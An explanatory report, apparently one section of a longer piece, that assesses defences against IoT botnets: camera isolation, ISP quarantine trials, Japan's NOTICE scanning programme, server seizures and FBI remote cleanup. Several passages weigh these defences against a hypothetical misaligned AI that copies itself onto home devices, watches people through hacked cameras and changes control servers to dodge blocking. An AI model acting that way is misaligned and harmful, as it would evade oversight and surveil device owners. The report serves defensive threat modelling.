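Other botnets rely on different weaknesses. According to Nokia, Aisuru exploits known flaws in routers and recorders, Jackskid tries common default passwords, and Kimwolf exploits a flaw in residential proxies. Installing updates would help most against Aisuru, and changing the password would help most against Jackskid. Neither would reliably stop Kimwolf, so the safest course is not to plug in a cheap TV box that may contain proxy software.

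An owner can take a camera off the open internet by setting the router to stop passing outside connections to it. The owner can usually still watch through the manufacturer's cloud service, but that means depending on the company's security, as Verkada's customers did. Someone who only watches from home doesn't need remote access and can switch it off entirely.

Keeping cameras and other household gadgets on a separate network limits the damage if one is hacked. An intruder could still watch through a hacked camera but would find it harder to reach the owner's laptop. If every gadget shares the same guest network, though, the camera may be exposed to a TV box that relays strangers' traffic. Some routers can reduce this risk by stopping devices on a guest network from contacting each other.

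Updates depend on the manufacturer as well as the owner. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' Impact on N-day Exploits* (2026) attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but fixed on only some devices. Fixes can take years or never happen. In 2026, the CameraSwarm operator was still exploiting flaws from 2021.

When a manufacturer stops providing updates, the owner can isolate the device or replace it. Replacement costs the most, but it may remove many of the weakest devices. Eto (2025) reports in *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況* (roughly, "The security of certified devices, as seen in IoT surveys") that 83–96% of the Japanese devices found with easily guessed logins were models released in 2019 or earlier. Older models may also make up much of what people own, so the figure doesn't show how much riskier they are than newer ones.

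### Cutting off infected customers

Internet providers can reach owners who don't know that anything is wrong. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found that more than 87% of the Mirai-infected addresses the researchers could classify belonged to home broadband providers. The researchers worked with a European provider that had several million customers.

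Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 customers with infected devices to three groups. The internet provider quarantined one group, emailed another and told the third nothing for two weeks. Customers in quarantine could reach only 41 websites, including webmail, online banking and security tools. If they tried to open any other page, they saw a notice about the infection and how to remove it. They could restore their own connection by filling in a form about what they had done to remove the infection, but lost this option after two quarantines within 30 days.

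| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine accounts for only 18 percentage points of the 92%, which is the gap between the first and last rows. The groups were small. After two weeks, three quarantined customers were still infected, compared with 11 of those who had received no warning. If quarantine had no effect, a difference in cleanup speed this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that quarantine helps, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

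Many emails seem to have gone unread. The researchers interviewed 16 customers in the email group, of whom eight remembered receiving the warning and six remembered reading it.

The cleanup rate was high even without a warning, partly because a restart removes Mirai. In the unwarned group, 37% of the infections appeared only once or twice and disappeared within an hour. But when the researchers restarted seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory, six became infected again, after an average of 2 to 47 minutes depending on the device. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it blocked all logins for 30 minutes after a wrong password.

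Yet only five of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment had another infection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain why the rate was so much lower than in the laboratory.

Quarantine may work less well for cameras, which are the most useful devices to an AI system for watching people. Across the groups, about half of the identified cameras and recorders were still infected after two weeks, compared with about a fifth of the routers and storage devices. The sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

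The interviews also give some evidence of what owners do when they learn of a problem. Of 60 customers who remembered reading a warning, 22 said they had disconnected a device, 22 had changed a password and 23 had reset a device. Only one mentioned updating a device's software, which suggests updates need to be automatic. About a third of the quarantined customers told the provider they had run antivirus software on their computer, which doesn't clean a camera. Many of them also disconnected the camera or another device, which at least keeps intruders out of it.

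These answers come from people who had just received a warning, most of them after losing their internet connection. Owners who have received no warning probably do less.

Quarantine is expensive for the provider. Of the 137 customers quarantined before or during the experiment, nearly half contacted the help desk. Twenty-two said they couldn't work, and six threatened to cancel their contract. Noroozian, in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, agrees that quarantine works but is costly. Much of the benefit goes to people outside the provider's network, so few providers have reason to pay for quarantine. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may need to make providers responsible.

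At least some companies can quarantine larger numbers of customers. Another presentation by Noroozian lists 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers at the Dutch provider KPN. Most of these customers were quarantined only once.

A provider can quarantine only the customers it knows are infected. The provider in the experiment used a list that, on a typical day, included only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' network telescope recorded.

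### Could providers spot an AI copying itself?

Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman warned that an AI worm on household devices would be "challenging to shut down", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). But Stanciuc reports that they argued internet providers could spot the very large files passing between devices and quarantine the customers involved.

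An upload's destination would be a better clue to such a worm than the upload's size, because cameras usually send video to a company's servers, not to a TV box in another home. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to about 5 gigabytes would take 33 minutes to upload at 20 megabits a second. A camera that streams to the cloud sends that much video in less than six hours, so size alone would not be enough to identify the worm.

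False alarms could still be a problem. Suppose a provider has five million customers, and 100 of them have a device that sends out a copy of a model each day. If 0.1% of the others send an equally large file to another home for ordinary reasons, such as sharing holiday videos, the provider would flag about 5,100 customers, and only 2% of them would have the worm. Checking whether the sender is a TV box or a laptop would remove many false alarms.

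This remains a proposal rather than a tested defence. It also wouldn't detect an AI system that controlled cameras remotely from a few servers.

### Searching a whole country

Japan has gone further than most countries in looking for vulnerable devices before intruders use them. In its NOTICE programme, which began in 2019, the communications ministry works with internet providers and the research institute NICT. A change in the law allows NICT to try logging in to other people's devices with about 600 common username and password combinations, so it can count weak passwords, which private scans leave out.

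When a login works, NICT gives the device's address to the internet provider, which identifies the customer and sends a warning. NICT says a support centre helps customers change their settings and update their software.

In April 2025, the programme scanned 125 million addresses and found 14,667 devices with easily guessed logins, or about one for every 8,500 addresses. Eto reports that another 4,119 had high-risk flaws in their built-in software. Like other scans, it misses devices behind home routers.

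The number of weak devices has fallen, but it is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed. For one group of login services, Eto and Kasama (2025), in *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years*, report a drop from a peak of 2,005 devices in December 2020 to 1,365 three years later, or 32%. If people replaced a tenth of their remaining old devices each year, that alone would have reduced the number by 27%. But newly connected devices kept adding to the count, so owners and providers probably fixed more devices than the net fall suggests.

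The programme did not compare warned owners with a group that received no warning. Without that comparison, the provider in the Dutch-led experiment could have credited its emails with cleaning up 77% of the infections, even though almost as many would have disappeared if it had sent none.

NOTICE's individual cases suggest that fixes happen fastest when a company can act for many customers at once.

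| What happened | Count before | Count after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider updated routers it had supplied | More than 4,000 | Repair completed | About two months |
| A provider for apartment buildings blocked outside access to routers | 13,939 | 1,295 | One month |
| A manufacturer issued an update and NOTICE sent warnings | About 6,000 | About 2,000 | Less than two months |
| NOTICE warned users of a mobile router | 616 | 407 | Three months |

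The third row counts devices that were spreading malicious software, while the others count devices with a weakness. The programme chose these cases as examples, so they may be more successful than average. But the difference between the second and fourth rows is large because the apartment provider changed its own network, whereas the warnings depended on owners reading and acting on them.

Owners often miss or dismiss emails warning them about insecure devices. Takashima (2026), in *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* (roughly, "IoT keeps growing, so why can't security keep up?"), describes a test of how people react to a NOTICE email. It caught the attention of only 5% of participants. About half didn't notice it, and another 40% noticed it but thought it was spam or irrelevant to them.

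Providers told the NOTICE programme that home users are hard to reach and can't act if they don't know which device has the problem. A provider also has nothing useful to tell an owner when no repair exists. NOTICE's counts tend to fall at first and then level off above zero.

Owners can also check their devices themselves. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a Japanese website, launched in 2022, that looks for infections and weaknesses in a visitor's home devices. With this approach the provider doesn't have to contact people, but it only helps those who are already concerned enough to visit the site.

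### Why seized servers come back

Police can also seize a botnet's control servers. On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized internet domains and servers belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, while Canadian and German police targeted the people who ran them. The U.S. Justice Department alleges that Aisuru alone had sent more than 200,000 attack commands.

Censys used a public database of malicious servers to track Aisuru's control addresses after the operation. Only 9% of the reported addresses remained active, but within four months the number of known addresses was more than double what it had been before the operation.

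Both figures can be true because the 9% covers only the old servers, while the later total also includes new ones. For example, if the database listed 100 addresses before the operation, nine of them survived. If it listed 200 four months later, at least 191 of those were new.

A seized control server is easy to replace because it can be an ordinary rented computer. The hard part of building a botnet is breaking into hundreds of thousands of devices, and the seizures left those devices in people's homes with the same weaknesses.

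The doubling may overstate the recovery. Members of the public submit the reports, and they may have searched harder after the operation made news. Operators may also have moved their servers more often to avoid another seizure. Ten servers that each moved to a new address every month could appear in the database as 40 addresses after four months.

The operation did have some lasting effects. Nokia, which took part, reports that Kimwolf is gone and that the botnets competing to replace it are smaller. The typical attack now comes from 20,000–30,000 devices instead of hundreds of thousands. But there are many more of these botnets, and the total number of devices taking part in attacks has grown.

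An earlier operation had a similarly short effect. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied police seizures of websites where customers pay to flood a target with traffic. Police seized 49 web addresses in December 2022, and more than half of the sites came back, after a median of one day. All the sites seized in May 2023 came back, after a median of two days. The first seizures cut the number of attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but the effect lasted at most about six weeks.

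The returning sites did lose 80–90% of their visitors, perhaps because customers couldn't find them or no longer trusted them. A misaligned AI system that used a botnet for its own purposes would have no customers to lose. Legal warnings would not deter it either, although they can deter people. Vu and colleagues describe a British campaign that spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts and kept attacks on British targets from growing for about six months.

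Internet providers can block a botnet's commands without waiting for the police to seize its servers, though the devices stay infected. Nokia reports that one provider used about 200 filters to stop roughly a terabit a second of malicious traffic leaving its network. The evidence is promising but limited, because Nokia sells a product for this kind of blocking and gives only a few examples.

### Cleaning devices without asking the owner

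With a court's permission, police can remove malicious software from people's devices. In an operation that the U.S. Justice Department announced in January 2024, the FBI deleted the KV Botnet's software from hundreds of American routers and temporarily blocked their contact with the botnet. Later that year, the FBI took control of servers used by another botnet, Raptor Train, and sent commands through them that disabled the malicious software on infected devices.

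Remote cleanup works even when owners would ignore an email, and it can clean thousands of devices in a short time. But it doesn't repair the weakness that let the intruders in. The Justice Department warned that restarting one of the KV Botnet routers would undo the FBI's protection and leave it open to reinfection. Most of the routers were so old that their manufacturers no longer provided updates, so the only lasting solution was to replace them.

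There are also good reasons to use this power sparingly. A faulty command could disable thousands of people's routers at once, and an American warrant doesn't give the FBI authority over devices in Brazil or Vietnam.

### An intruder that adapts

Nobody has tested these measures in people's homes against an AI system that changes its methods when one fails. The comparison below is therefore inferred from how each measure works and how it performed against human intruders.

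| Measure | Who has to act | Main cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a camera off the open internet | Owner or provider | Less convenient remote viewing | No other route into the home or cloud service |
| Unique password | Owner | A few minutes | No way around the login |
| Updates | Manufacturer, sometimes owner | Years of continued work | The repair arriving before the intruder |
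| Replacing old equipment | Owner | A new device | The new device being more secure |
| Quarantine | Provider | Staff time and lost customers | Detecting the infection |
| Scanning and warning | Government, provider and owner | A national programme | Finding the device and persuading its owner |
| Blocking commands | Provider | Keeping the list current | Recognising the control servers |
| Seizing control servers | Police and courts | A long investigation | The intruder needing those servers |

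Taking a camera off the internet should be the most reliable protection, because it works even if nobody recognises the intruder. An AI system can't guess the password of a camera it can't contact. It could still look for another way into the home network, such as a TV box, so this step alone doesn't make the whole home safe.

Blocking commands is much easier to get around. If Aisuru's known addresses doubled while only 9% of the old ones remained, a list made just before the seizures would have covered less than 5% of the known addresses four months later. Providers would have to update such a list constantly, and an AI system might be able to change servers faster than Aisuru's operators did.

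An update permanently protects a device against the flaw it repairs, but it has to be installed before intruders exploit that flaw. If half of the remaining vulnerable devices are updated each month, half will still be open to intruders who need a month to learn how to exploit the flaw, and 98% will be open to intruders who use AI to do it in a day. The faster case is plausible, because the experimental worm from Toronto exploited flaws that had become public after its model's training ended. Automatic updates would help by shortening the delay before devices are repaired.

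A provider can quarantine a device however the intruder got in, but it has to notice the infection first. Mirai was fairly easy to detect because infected devices constantly scanned for other devices to infect. A compromised camera that only sends its pictures to a different server would look much more like a normal camera. Quarantine is therefore likely to work better against worms and floods of traffic than against quiet surveillance.

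Çetin and colleagues expect cleanup to succeed less often once malware commonly survives a restart. The CameraSwarm operator's hidden accounts can already survive a factory reset. An owner who finds one on a camera with no available fix would do best to unplug the camera.
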